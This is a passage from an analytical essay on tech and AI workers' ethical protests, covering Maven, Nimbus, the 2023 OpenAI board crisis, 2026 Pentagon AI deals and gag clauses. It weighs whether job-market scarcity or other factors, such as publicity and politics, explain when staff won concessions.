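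The signatories made up about 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce, whereas about 5% of Google's full-time staff signed the Maven letter. It is unclear whether Google disclosed anything as a result. TurnTrout's campaign inside Google DeepMind over Homeland Security's contractors failed. In April 2026, Google also signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon, despite a petition from more than 600 employees.

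Asking for disclosure makes sense as a first step, since people can't refuse to work on a contract they have never heard of.

### What the companies say in their defence

The companies' best argument is that protests disrupt work. Engineers can't work if colleagues have taken over their office, and a company that allows this for one cause will find it hard to forbid it for another. That is a good reason to punish the people who occupied Kurian's office, but a much weaker reason to fire someone over a lunchtime vigil, and it hardly applies to posting a news link in an internal channel.

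Managers also have to consider employees who disagree with the objectors. Some Microsoft staff who spoke up for Israel said that pro-Palestinian colleagues had made them feel unsafe, according to Fortune. Outsiders can't easily judge such complaints, which came from both sides. The Google protesters wanted the company to do more to protect its Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees.

Customers need to know that a cloud service will still be there next year. A government that keeps its tax or health records with a cloud provider has good reason to insist that the provider's employees can't cut off access by petitioning. Smith also told staff that privacy was good for business because customers had to be able to trust the company. But Microsoft stopped serving one unit without abandoning the rest of the Israeli government, so a supplier can promise reliable service and still enforce a ban on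 mass surveillance.

The companies also object to employees making foreign policy. The argument is that Google's engineers are unelected and disagree with one another, so a well-organised minority could end up deciding which governments get modern computing. But Google's executives are unelected too. Smith reminded staff that Microsoft was not a government, then added that, like every company, it decided which products and services to offer. Someone at the company has to make that decision, so the disagreement is over how much say staff should have in it.

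The Microsoft case also shows that companies have a selfish reason to listen, because managers who treat every such complaint as politics may learn from a newspaper that their own rules were broken. Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence of a problem while protesters were making serious accusations, but its second review supported part of what the Guardian had reported.

### Which of these methods need a slack job market?

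Mass firings of objecting staff depend most on a weak job market. Companies fired individual organisers even during the boom, but firing 50 people at once is much safer for a company when rivals are not eager to hire and colleagues are unlikely to quit in protest. William Fitzgerald, a former Google employee who now works in advocacy, told the Washington Post that employers "feel they can get away with stuff". Ignoring a petition is also safer in a weak job market, and layoffs let managers get rid of critics quietly.

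The job market has less effect on limits on discussion. A company can delete posts and shorten staff meetings at any time, and Google began restricting access to internal information in 2019, when good engineers were very hard to find. Such rules might put off some applicants in a boom, but few people choose an employer based on its rules for internal discussion. Non-disparagement clauses also work in any market, since people sign them before they have anything to criticise. They may be more useful to employers when workers are scarce, because more people can then afford to quit and speak out.

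Executives may now be more motivated to restrain employee activism, as well as more able to. According to Intelligencer's *Silicon Valley Employees Are Starting to Protest Again*, tech leaders came to feel that they had let activism go too far. Several also moved closer to President Trump and gave millions to his inauguration. Executives who regret tolerating activism would probably try to restrain it even if hiring became difficult again, though doing so would be riskier.

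Contract terms like those of Nimbus don't depend on a slack labor market. Google and Amazon accepted them in 2021, near the height of the hiring boom. The terms could still be in force in the 2040s if Israel uses its right to extend the deal.

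## Do AI researchers still have the leverage that other staff lost?

While most big tech companies have been cutting staff, Google DeepMind has been trying to keep its researchers. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that attrition worries the lab's human resources team so much that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years. If being hard to replace gives staff power over a company's decisions, researchers at DeepMind and rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic should still have plenty. In 2026 some of them tried to use that power to limit what the American military could do with their models.

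### Why the market split

Few people know how to train the most capable AI models, because few have had the chance to learn. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies can afford, and each company puts only a few people in charge. In 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on AI pay in China, a headhunter estimates that about 200 people in the country could lead a large run. Universities can't give their students this kind of practice, so new PhDs may not ease the shortage of AI specialists in the way Belfield thought possible in 2020.

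According to 智能涌现, one full experiment on a large model can cost more than 100 million yuan (roughly $14 million), so choosing the wrong method can waste far more than several researchers' salaries. Researchers call the accumulated knowledge of what works a "recipe". It includes the mix of training data and the many experiments that failed. Anyone who leaves takes this knowledge with them, and some start sharing it in job interviews.

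An employer has to find a replacement when an ordinary programmer leaves for an insurance company, but when a leading researcher leaves for a rival lab, it also faces a stronger competitor. This increases r, the cost of losing one employee in the earlier bargaining model. 宁明亮Seerning (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that companies set the highest salaries based on how much they would lose if a rival hired the person.

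Companies can afford to think this way because salaries are small compared with what they spend on equipment. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centres, chips and other capital investment in 2026. Companies such as Meta have cut other staff, including ordinary engineers, partly to pay for this. The extra chips also make the few people who can use them well more valuable.

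宁明亮Seerning also warns that this premium depends on training skill being the scarcest thing in AI. If that changes, a researcher's pay will fall even if she is as good as ever. Some DeepMind employees have a similar worry, and told Steinhorn they wanted to unionise before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too.

### Pay and poaching

The most famous pay figure is one of the least reliable. In mid-2025, Meta was reportedly offering top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann both said the offers were real. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the number combined several kinds of pay. Altman was losing staff to Meta, so he had some reason to make its recruits look greedy.

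More ordinary figures are still very high. 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, gives a range of $500,000 to $2 million a year for senior researchers at DeepMind and an average of about $1.5 million in stock for OpenAI employees, but warns that some published numbers are inflated. The competition has also spread to engineers who are good at working with AI but don't train frontier models. Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026) describes how Serval, a startup trying to fill 100 engineering jobs, offered each recruit a $30,000 signing bonus and a $10,000 holiday, and paid employees $30,000 for a successful referral.

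Researchers move often. Over one year, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to figures that 宁明亮Seerning takes from the data source People in AI. Some of the 785 may have been laid off. In the same data, the median researcher at Anthropic had been there for only 0.8 years, but Anthropic's research staff had grown by about 150%, so at least 60% of them must have joined within the year. The median would therefore have been under a year even if nobody had left.

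At least in AI research, some people can still walk across the street into a better job, like the engineer Doctorow describes. In June 2026, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on predicting protein structures, left Google for Anthropic. Within three days of his departure, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. In July, Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, resigned because of exhaustion. Two days later, she was reported to be joining OpenAI to lead a research programme (新智元, *Anthropic CEO急了*, 2026).

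People who can leave won't necessarily do so over ethics. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned staff that more and more recruits were joining for the money rather than the mission, according to 新智元. Someone who joined for the money can threaten to leave for higher pay, but seems less likely to give up that pay over a military contract. A manager can also keep such a person with a bonus, which wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the work.

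### The threat to leave OpenAI in 2023

AI staff made their most powerful threat to leave in November 2023. The board of a non-profit then controlled OpenAI. Its legal duty was to the non-profit's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, which it was supposed to put ahead of investors' profits. On Friday 17 November the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit the same day.

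On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced it was hiring both men to run a new AI lab. OpenAI's employees then published a letter saying they might resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated the two men and stepped down. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a board member had voted to fire Altman. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of its four remaining members left.

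The board had good reason to believe the threat. Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI, and its chief technology officer said publicly that it would match their pay. In terms of the earlier model, the cost of job loss had fallen to almost nothing, because nobody would have to spend even one month searching for work.

Because nearly everyone agreed, there was also no problem getting enough people to act at once. Not signing soon became risky, since anyone who stayed might have ended up working at an empty company.

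Employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's firing put the sale in doubt. Some may have signed out of loyalty and others to save the sale, but the two motives didn't conflict. The case is therefore a poor guide to ethical objections, where following your conscience usually costs you money.

We don't know how many would really have gone to Microsoft. Moving would have meant giving up a stake in a fast-growing company, and some of them may have been counting on the board to give in first.

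It is also unclear whether anything could have saved the board's position. According to the staff letter, the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A board that believed this could in theory have held out even if all the staff left. But the staff would have carried on with similar work at Microsoft, where no non-profit board could have stopped them. Holding out might therefore have destroyed OpenAI without slowing the technology down.

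The staff wanted Altman back as their boss. That isn't an ethical objection in the sense used here, because the dispute wasn't about a product or a customer. Helen Toner, a former board member, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the events found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required it to fire him. Whoever was right, employees who were hard to replace used their leverage to overrule the board, whose job was to hold the company to its mission.

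### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful" purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave the company until Friday 27 February to drop them.

On the day before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their executives to insist on the same limits. The signatories accused the Pentagon of playing on each company's fear that its rival would agree first, and argued that this would fail if employees of both companies made their position known. Axios counted more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI that evening (*Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*). By 10 March there were nearly 900 (Nolan 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees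 back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

This campaign was a new kind because it tried to organise staff across two rivals. A company that turns down a contract usually expects a competitor to take it, which gives managers an easy reply to objectors. That reply would no longer work if staff at all the leading labs could get the same limits.

But the letter was much weaker than the one at OpenAI in 2023, whose signers threatened mass resignation. This letter's signers, who could remain anonymous, hoped that "our leaders will put aside their differences and stand together" (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*). The 900 signers made up well under 1% of the two companies' combined workforce, though the share among researchers must have been higher, since most of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees don't work on AI.

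That Thursday evening, Altman seemed to agree with the signatories. In a memo that Axios obtained for *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, he told staff that OpenAI had long opposed using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons and called these "our main red lines". He also said he was looking for a deal with the Pentagon, and he got one on Friday, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a term it had previously applied only to foreign companies.

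OpenAI said its agreement protected the same limits, but critics found large loopholes in it. Staff complained and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman later apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that the contract seemed to guarantee that the military would not use OpenAI's models for some kinds of domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI has published only part of the contract, so unpublished terms may weaken that guarantee. Still, this is the closest staff came to winning a concession on a military contract in 2026, and they had the help of pressure from customers.

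Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". In August she joined Anthropic, according to 钟. Her move is roughly what Hassabis had in mind when he told researchers in 2019 to vote with their feet, and it shows that a well-known objector could still find another good job.

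Anthropic was already attracting people from OpenAI before the dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis. 钟 cites a February 2026 report by the data company SignalFire, which found that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Some may have moved because they trusted Anthropic more, but its rapid growth and rising share value explain the moves equally well.

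### Google's agreement with the Pentagon

Google took longer to sign. In March, Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on it because it had dropped Project Maven in 2018, according to a New York Times report quoted by TurnTrout. Some were also worried because Google researchers had backed Anthropic's lawsuits against the government. More than 30 OpenAI and DeepMind employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had signed an amicus brief (a legal argument from outsiders to a case) supporting Anthropic.

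The 2018 protest still had some influence eight years later, because the customer's officials feared that Google might back out again. That fear may have delayed the deal, but it probably also gave Google a reason to accept generous terms to prove that it had changed.

In late April, more than 600 Google employees sent Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to reject any classified AI work. Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon hours after they made the letter public, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The agreement lets the military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. It says that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Bullock reads the agreement as also requiring Google to remove any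 model safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

Being hard to replace doesn't help AI researchers object to a contract they don't know about, and Google never announced the deal internally. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of it, and that some did not know about the letter either. The letter eventually got about a thousand signatures, far fewer than the nearly 5,000 against Maven. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, where the Maven protest had begun.

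Several employees did leave. In June, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on security for Google's Android phone software, announced that he was leaving because management had "lost its moral compass". The decision had become "unavoidable", according to the title page of *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). In October, two DeepMind researchers resigned over the company's military work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

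One of the two was Sofia Liguori, who had already objected to Project Nimbus. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public and used up sick leave and holiday instead. She formally resigned on 20 October with a letter that urged colleagues to "stay human". Hers is one of the few clear cases of a researcher withdrawing labour over the deal before resigning. But her absence would not have delayed anything the Pentagon wanted, though it may have delayed the project she had been working on, which was to route electricity more efficiently.

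Most of her colleagues would have had the same problem. Unlike Maven, which needed specially adapted software, the Pentagon's 2026 deal was for a general-purpose model that Google was building anyway. To slow the deal, researchers would have had to stop working on Gemini altogether. Liguori thinks this would be very effective, because models like Gemini need constant maintenance and companies "cannot afford strikes", but nobody has tried it.

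### The plan to find one irreplaceable person

Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, considered how to make a threat that Google would take seriously. He assumed that Pichai would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. But AI talent is "top-heavy", and a few stars hold the most important teams together, so ten of the right people might be enough. He then decided that Jeff Dean alone might be enough.

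Dean was an excellent choice because he was one of Google's first employees, had helped lead Gemini, and had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In the bargaining model, his r might be larger than V, the value of the whole project. Turner also thought that a single person would be harder to divide than a group. If several senior people threatened to leave together, Pichai could offer some of them a $15 million retention bonus. Once a few accepted, the rest would doubt that leaving could change anything.

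About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act, and several senior employees indicated they would support him if he confronted Pichai. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body, to give Dean something specific to ask for. Turner took it to a lunch with Dean in March. He won't say what they discussed, except that Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to two senior policy staff. They never told Turner what they thought of it.

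Turner infers from the lack of binding concessions in the final deal that Dean never threatened to leave. This is reasonable but not certain, since Dean could have made a threat in private and then backed down, or Pichai could have decided that angering the government would be worse than losing him. Google's ethics review also had some power, as the company apparently stopped bidding for a separate drone contract.

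In August, Dean left to start a company with three other senior Google researchers. Pichai tried over several meetings to persuade them to stay, according to a report quoted by TurnTrout. Dean talked about the fun and freedom of a startup and did not publicly connect his departure with the Pentagon. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google agreed to invest in the new company.

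Pichai's efforts suggest that Turner was right about how much Google would dislike losing Dean. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) lists the departure of top researchers, along with late models, among the company's main problems that summer. But the people whose exits hurt Google most did not publicly make their departures conditional on the Pentagon deal. Most of those who did leave over the deal were easier for Google to do without.

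### Gag clauses at OpenAI and DeepMind

Researchers have had more success with non-disparagement clauses. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose vested stock, which already belonged to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, even though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

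OpenAI backed down within a week. It told former employees that it would not take away their vested stock, and released nearly all of them from their promise not to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to their stock, although Vox found the relevant terms in company documents he had signed.

DeepMind's clause was part of the employment contract and lasted for life. Liguori, who published hers when she resigned, says she found no other frontier lab with one as restrictive. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee said that if Google could not enforce the clause, the only reason to have it was "to basically intimidate people".

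The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google promised British staff in November not to enforce the clause against critics who had left, and that it began removing the clause from new contracts but left old ones unchanged. OpenAI had gone further by cancelling its own clause, which is harder to reverse than a promise not to enforce one. By December, Google was considering changing the old contracts too, according to Steinhorn.

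### Why did they win on speech and lose on contracts?

OpenAI and Google gave up very little by dropping their gag clauses. Neither lost customers over it. Suing a former researcher for talking about the dangers of AI would have looked terrible, and in many cases British law already prevents employers from using contracts to silence whistleblowers. Bad publicity alone could have made either company back down, and both did so within days of damaging press reports.

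Competition for researchers also affects a gag clause more directly than it affects a military contract. The clause is a term of employment, like pay or holidays, so a lab that insists on it may lose applicants to one that doesn't. Even a recruit with no views on autonomous weapons may dislike promising never to criticise Google. The Pentagon deal bothered a smaller group, and Google could hope that most of them would get used to it.

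Few people quit over the military contracts. At least four Google employees, including Turner, left over its military work in 2026, while about a dozen resigned over Maven, when Google was less worried about losing AI researchers. Others may have left without giving a reason. Even if losing each of the four cost Google $20 million, far more than the invented $700,000 used earlier, the total would be only $80 million. Google could absorb that, since it plans to spend many billions of dollars on data centres.

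The government also made refusing far riskier than it had been in 2018. Google lost future business when it dropped Maven, but nobody tried to punish it. In 2026 its executives had just seen the government give Anthropic a label that at first could have forced every military contractor to stop using its models. For Google, V therefore included the contract and everything else the government might take away. A judge later called the government's treatment of Anthropic illegal retaliation, but Google could not have counted on that.

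Government pressure can't explain everything, because Anthropic refused despite it and OpenAI reopened its contract after a public backlash. But the pressure makes it hard to know what a serious threat from researchers would have achieved. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that a lab will give in when nearly all its staff are ready to leave, but Microsoft had offered them jobs, and no government was pressing the lab to refuse. Nobody made a comparable threat over the Pentagon deals, so the events of 2026 are better evidence of how rarely researchers use their leverage on ethical questions than of how much leverage they have.

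The freedom to criticise could still affect later contracts. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit only after the press published specific allegations, and former employees are well placed to supply such details. Google's concession doesn't allow its former employees to reveal confidential information, but it should make them less afraid to tell reporters why they left.

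## How much of the rise and fall was due to the job market?

If tech workers had influence over ethical questions because they were scarce, they should have won most often when employers were struggling to hire, and least often after the layoffs. Famous cases are a poor test of this because people remember the victories of 2018 and the mass firings of 2024 better than the disputes in between. A few researchers have counted protests more systematically, or asked engineers what they do when they think their work is harmful.

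### Protests at Google and Microsoft

For *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) searched an archive of American newspapers going back to the 1980s for actions by Google and Microsoft workers. The search, in March 2025, returned 11,859 articles. Abdalla kept 1,201 whose titles looked relevant, and 154 remained after a full reading. These described 153 actions. Anything a person or group did to advance a political or social goal counted as an action, including a lone resignation or a walkout.

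Anonymous leaks to the press and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22% of the actions. Lawsuits made up 16%. The most common cause, at 28%, was the working environment, which includes pay, benefits and employment status. Diversity and identity accounted for 16%, Palestine and opposition to war for 14%, and sexual harassment for 10%.

Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and began to fall around 2020, well before the mass layoffs of late 2022, so the layoffs can't have started the decline. A shortage of good programmers alone doesn't explain the rise very well. They were also hard to hire in the early 2010s, when newspapers reported little from either company besides leaks and lawsuits.

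These numbers depend on what editors choose to cover, as Abdalla points out, and editors may have lost interest once protests at Google stopped being new. More than half of the actions concerned working conditions, diversity or harassment. Only 22 were about Palestine or war, which is too few to show a reliable trend in ethical objections from one year to the next. The count also gives a walkout by 20,000 people the same weight as one resignation, and it ends before Microsoft's staff set up camp at its headquarters in August 2025.

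Abdalla, who wrote the study to help activists, thinks their successes have become rarer. One reason given is that companies now punish protesters more and sign contracts that staff pressure can't cancel. This is plausible, but the study counts actions, not outcomes, so the claim that successes have become rarer depends on well-known cases such as Maven and Dragonfly.

### The rest of the industry

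Tan and Nedzhvetskaya (2020) run a larger archive called Collective Action in Tech, which covers the whole industry but only includes things workers did together. Its creators searched news databases for words like "employee" near words like "petition" or "strike" (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022, *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*). Readers sent in about 5% of the entries. When Abdalla compared the two collections for Google and Microsoft, only about 40% of the actions appeared in both. Each must therefore miss many actions, although both show a similar rise and fall at the two companies.

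Worker activism across the industry may not have declined so early. The archive recorded more than a hundred workplace actions in 2020 despite the pandemic, according to Jacobin's *Tech Workers at Every Level Can Organize to Build Power* (2021). The early drop could mostly reflect a decline at Google, which had recently fired several organisers and accounted for more of the actions in Abdalla's data than Microsoft did.

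Boag and colleagues sorted the archive's entries on ethics up to 2021 into 150 separate actions. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions and only 11 were protest strikes. If companies gave in because they feared losing their staff's labour, they mostly did so without staff withdrawing any. That is possible, since a letter can work as a warning, but it means we can't tell from the archive whether managers were worried about resignations or bad publicity.

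*Unlikely Organizers* (2025), which Tan wrote with Natalia Luka and Emily Mazo, examines why American tech workers have turned to labour organising. It appeared in ILR Review (MIT DUSP, *JS Tan ILR Review Article*). The researchers analysed dozens of cases of activism at companies like Google and Microsoft, over issues such as military and immigration work, and found that labour organising often followed. Noam Scheiber described the results in the New York Times (reposted by forum user multiplewolves, 2025). The researchers suspected that employers had caused the organising by cracking down. Mazo said professionals had suddenly realised, "I'm actually in a worker-boss relationship."

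On this account, staff learned the limits of their influence while they were still hard to replace, and people who had never protested learned the same thing later from layoffs. One organiser quoted in Rutgers SMLR's *Tech layoffs have created perfect moment tech workers get organized* said that seeing high performers lose their jobs had made colleagues more open to collective action. A weak job market may therefore make workers keener to organise while making each of them easier to punish, which could be why the number of protests is a poor guide to their power.

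### What engineers do about their concerns

*People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) found that 16% of British AI workers had left a company over harm to society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. The pollster Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 tech workers in February and March 2019 for the think tank Doteveryone, where Miller and Coldicutt worked. Employers were struggling to hire at the time, and AI specialists were especially scarce, so the gap looks like good evidence that people act on their principles when they can easily find another job.

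Roughly half of the gap, though, arises simply because AI workers ran into more decisions that troubled them. In the survey, 59% of AI workers had seen a decision they thought could harm people or society, compared with 28% of tech workers overall. Among those who had seen one, 27% of AI workers left, compared with 18% overall. If AI workers had left at the 18% rate, about 11% of them would still have quit over such a decision, which is roughly halfway between the 5% of tech workers overall and the 16% of AI workers who did. The numbers are also small, as only 53 people in the whole survey had left a job for this reason.

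Speaking up seems to have worked surprisingly well. Of those who reported a concern, 79% said it was resolved satisfactorily, rising to 93% among AI workers. But the concerns included inadequate testing and addictive features as well as surveillance, and a manager can order more tests without giving up a customer. We have no matching survey from after the layoffs, so we can't tell whether managers have become less responsive.

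Another study found that software engineers had much less power, though the job market was probably just as good. In May 2022, David Gray Widder, then a doctoral student in software engineering, wrote in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (Widder, 2022) that engineers with unmet concerns could leave with "only a small if any gap in employment". The article ended by asking readers to fill in a survey about ethical concerns at work. A year later, *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reported that even relatively powerful software engineers often lacked the power to resolve their concerns. Their own precarious circumstances held some of them back, as did their companies' incentives.

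*It's about power* draws on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews from five continents. The survey was probably the one Widder had advertised, in which case many respondents answered around when tech unemployment in America was below 2%. Some worked for non-profits, contractors or firms outside the tech industry, where they may have had less leverage than at Google. People who volunteer for such a survey may also have had unusually bad experiences. Still, the paper's findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that a shortage of programmers generally let them refuse harmful work.

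*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) surveyed 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley after the layoffs. It asked what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict freedoms through their work, for example by creating a security feature that could be used to watch citizens. About 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or raise the matter with someone more senior. The paper suggests that those who comply may be worried about their jobs, feel a duty to do the work, or expect somebody else to do it anyway.

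The British and Californian surveys measured different things, so comparing them can't show whether engineers have become less willing to object. In the British survey, only 10% of people who had seen a harmful decision did nothing, but those who acted often just talked to a colleague. They were reporting what they had done, while the Californians were predicting how they would handle an order. Neither survey used a comparison group or followed the same people from a good job market into a bad one.

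### Four comparisons

Individual disputes can at least show whether a shortage of workers was enough for staff to win, and whether they ever won without one. The table sorts some of the main cases by how strong the job market was for the people who objected.

| Job market for the staff involved | Company gave way | Company held firm |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | Google on Maven and Dragonfly (2018) | Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce on immigration work (2018), GitHub on ICE (2019), Google on Gebru (2020), Google on the Pentagon (2026) |
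| Slack | Microsoft on Unit 8200 (2025) | Google on Nimbus (2024) |

Staff sometimes failed when labor was scarce (top right of the table) and sometimes succeeded when it was not (bottom left).

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce were all competing for engineers in June 2018, when their staff objected to government contracts, but only Google gave one up. The Google protesters had gone further than the others. About a dozen had resigned, and a group of respected engineers had refused related work. AI specialists were also harder to replace than engineers who maintain email. Workers at the other companies may have had leverage and never used it, but in that case scarcity is only part of the explanation, and it doesn't explain why Google's staff were so much bolder.

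Employers were hiring frantically in 2021 and early 2022, so worker power should have peaked then, but reported protests at Google and Microsoft had already fallen. Companies were still taking on controversial projects in 2021, when Google and Amazon took on Nimbus and Microsoft agreed to its enormous headset deal with the Army. The drop in protests therefore can't be explained by managers avoiding such projects because they knew how staff would react.

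Other firms also felt able to punish employees. OnLabor's *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power* reports that Netflix fired a leader of its transgender employees' group who had helped organise a walkout over a comedy special, although the company said it suspected the person of leaking data. The pandemic may explain some of the quiet at Google and Microsoft, because people working from home can't easily gather in a lobby.

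Tech companies made some concessions even when the job market was weak. Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200 in September 2025, when tech unemployment was well above its level during the boom. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all stopped or suspended sales of facial recognition in June 2020, when the pandemic had pushed American unemployment to about 11%, though tech workers fared better than most. Boag and colleagues trace the 2020 decision to years of work by academics, civil rights groups and employees, which made stopping the "safe" choice once protests over George Floyd's murder began. In both years, employees had outside help and the companies gave up little revenue.

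Managers don't always give way to workers who would be hard to replace. Timnit Gebru lost her job in 2020 despite her rare skills, and DeepMind's researchers could not stop Google's agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026, even though the company was struggling to keep them. These cases are limited evidence against the job market explanation, because Gebru was one person and hardly anyone threatened to leave over the Pentagon deal.

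### What else could explain it?

The cost of giving in clearly matters at the extremes. Boag and colleagues quote a rule from the union organiser Jane McAlevey, "High concession costs require high power." They also describe a pledge not to build databases that would target people by religion or national origin. Tech workers began signing it in December 2016 because Donald Trump had talked about tracking Muslims. It gathered 2,843 signatures, and companies including Google, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft promised not to help build a Muslim registry. The companies gave up no revenue, since nobody had ordered a registry, whereas leaving Nimbus would cost far more.

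Contract size does little to explain why GitHub kept a contract and Google gave one up. GitHub's licence was worth less than $200,000, while Google's sales team expected its work to grow to $250 million a year.

Bad publicity explains the concessions better. It accompanied nearly all of them, including those over Project Maven and Unit 8200. Belfield argued that companies that sell to the public are more exposed to it, though this can't explain why Google and Amazon, which both do, responded differently. Publicity isn't entirely separate from worker power, because employees supply much of it through leaks and open letters, but they can do this even when workers aren't scarce.

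Belfield also credits a shared culture among AI researchers, and one of his examples largely separates the effect of culture from that of the job market. In April 2018, 50 researchers said they would stop collaborating with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons. The boycotters were fellow academics rather than KAIST employees, so a boycott would have threatened the university's reputation and research partnerships without leaving it any vacancies to fill.

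IPS Journal's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too* notes that similar convictions are common among tech staff, who often choose their careers partly because they think technology can benefit society. These convictions help explain why people objected at all. They explain less well why protests fell off so soon after 2019, unless the convictions changed quickly or newcomers didn't share them.

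Political events explain the timing of protests better than the job market does. Abdalla connects waves of action to the #MeToo movement in 2017 and 2018, Floyd's murder in 2020, and Israeli attacks on Palestinians in 2021 and from 2023. These waves came in both good and bad job markets. Political events don't predict whether protesters will win, but the government's position seems important to the outcome. Google dropped Dragonfly, as the US government wanted. When the government wanted AI companies to accept military work in 2026, Google and OpenAI signed agreements. Maven is the main exception.

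Executives' beliefs probably matter too. In Miklian and Hoelscher's survey, 81% of developers said the chief executive's or founder's beliefs influenced their products a fair amount or a great deal. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed just over 300 people in similar roles about the responsible use of generative AI. Support from leaders and company principles made some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely. Product managers could carry out small checks on their own, but needed support from leaders to delay a product.

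Both surveys rely on employees' perceptions, and employees may attribute commercial decisions to the boss's values. Executives' views may also be partly a reaction to worker power. According to LPE Project's *Tech's Turn to Trump was a Labor Story*, the tech elite's move to the right was part of a broader effort to suppress worker activism. If so, labor scarcity may have helped staff in 2018 and later hurt them by giving executives a reason to fight back.

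The best rival explanation for the decline is that companies learned from the 2018 protests. Google began firing organisers and restricting internal information in 2019, and it accepted the Nimbus terms in 2021, while engineers were scarce. This explanation fits the early fall in protests much better than the layoffs do. Belfield had expected something like it in 2020, warning that activists' window of influence might shrink as the issues became less new and more political. But it can't easily explain everything, since the weak job market probably made the mass firings of 2024 feel safer to Google.

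### Necessary, sufficient or helpful?

A shortage of workers was not enough to make companies give in, since most of those that faced protests in the tight job market of 2018 and 2019 kept the disputed business. It wasn't necessary for small concessions either. Its effect on large concessions is harder to judge, because in these cases only Google gave up a large piece of business under staff pressure in a tight market, and no company did so in a slack one. Much of the popular argument about the job market therefore depends on what a few Google executives were thinking in 2018.

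The shortage of workers probably made staff bolder and managers slower to punish them, but publicity, politics and how much the company would have to give up probably had more to do with whether staff won. The layoffs came too late to have started the decline, but they probably prolonged it and made harsh responses, such as the 2024 firings, less risky.

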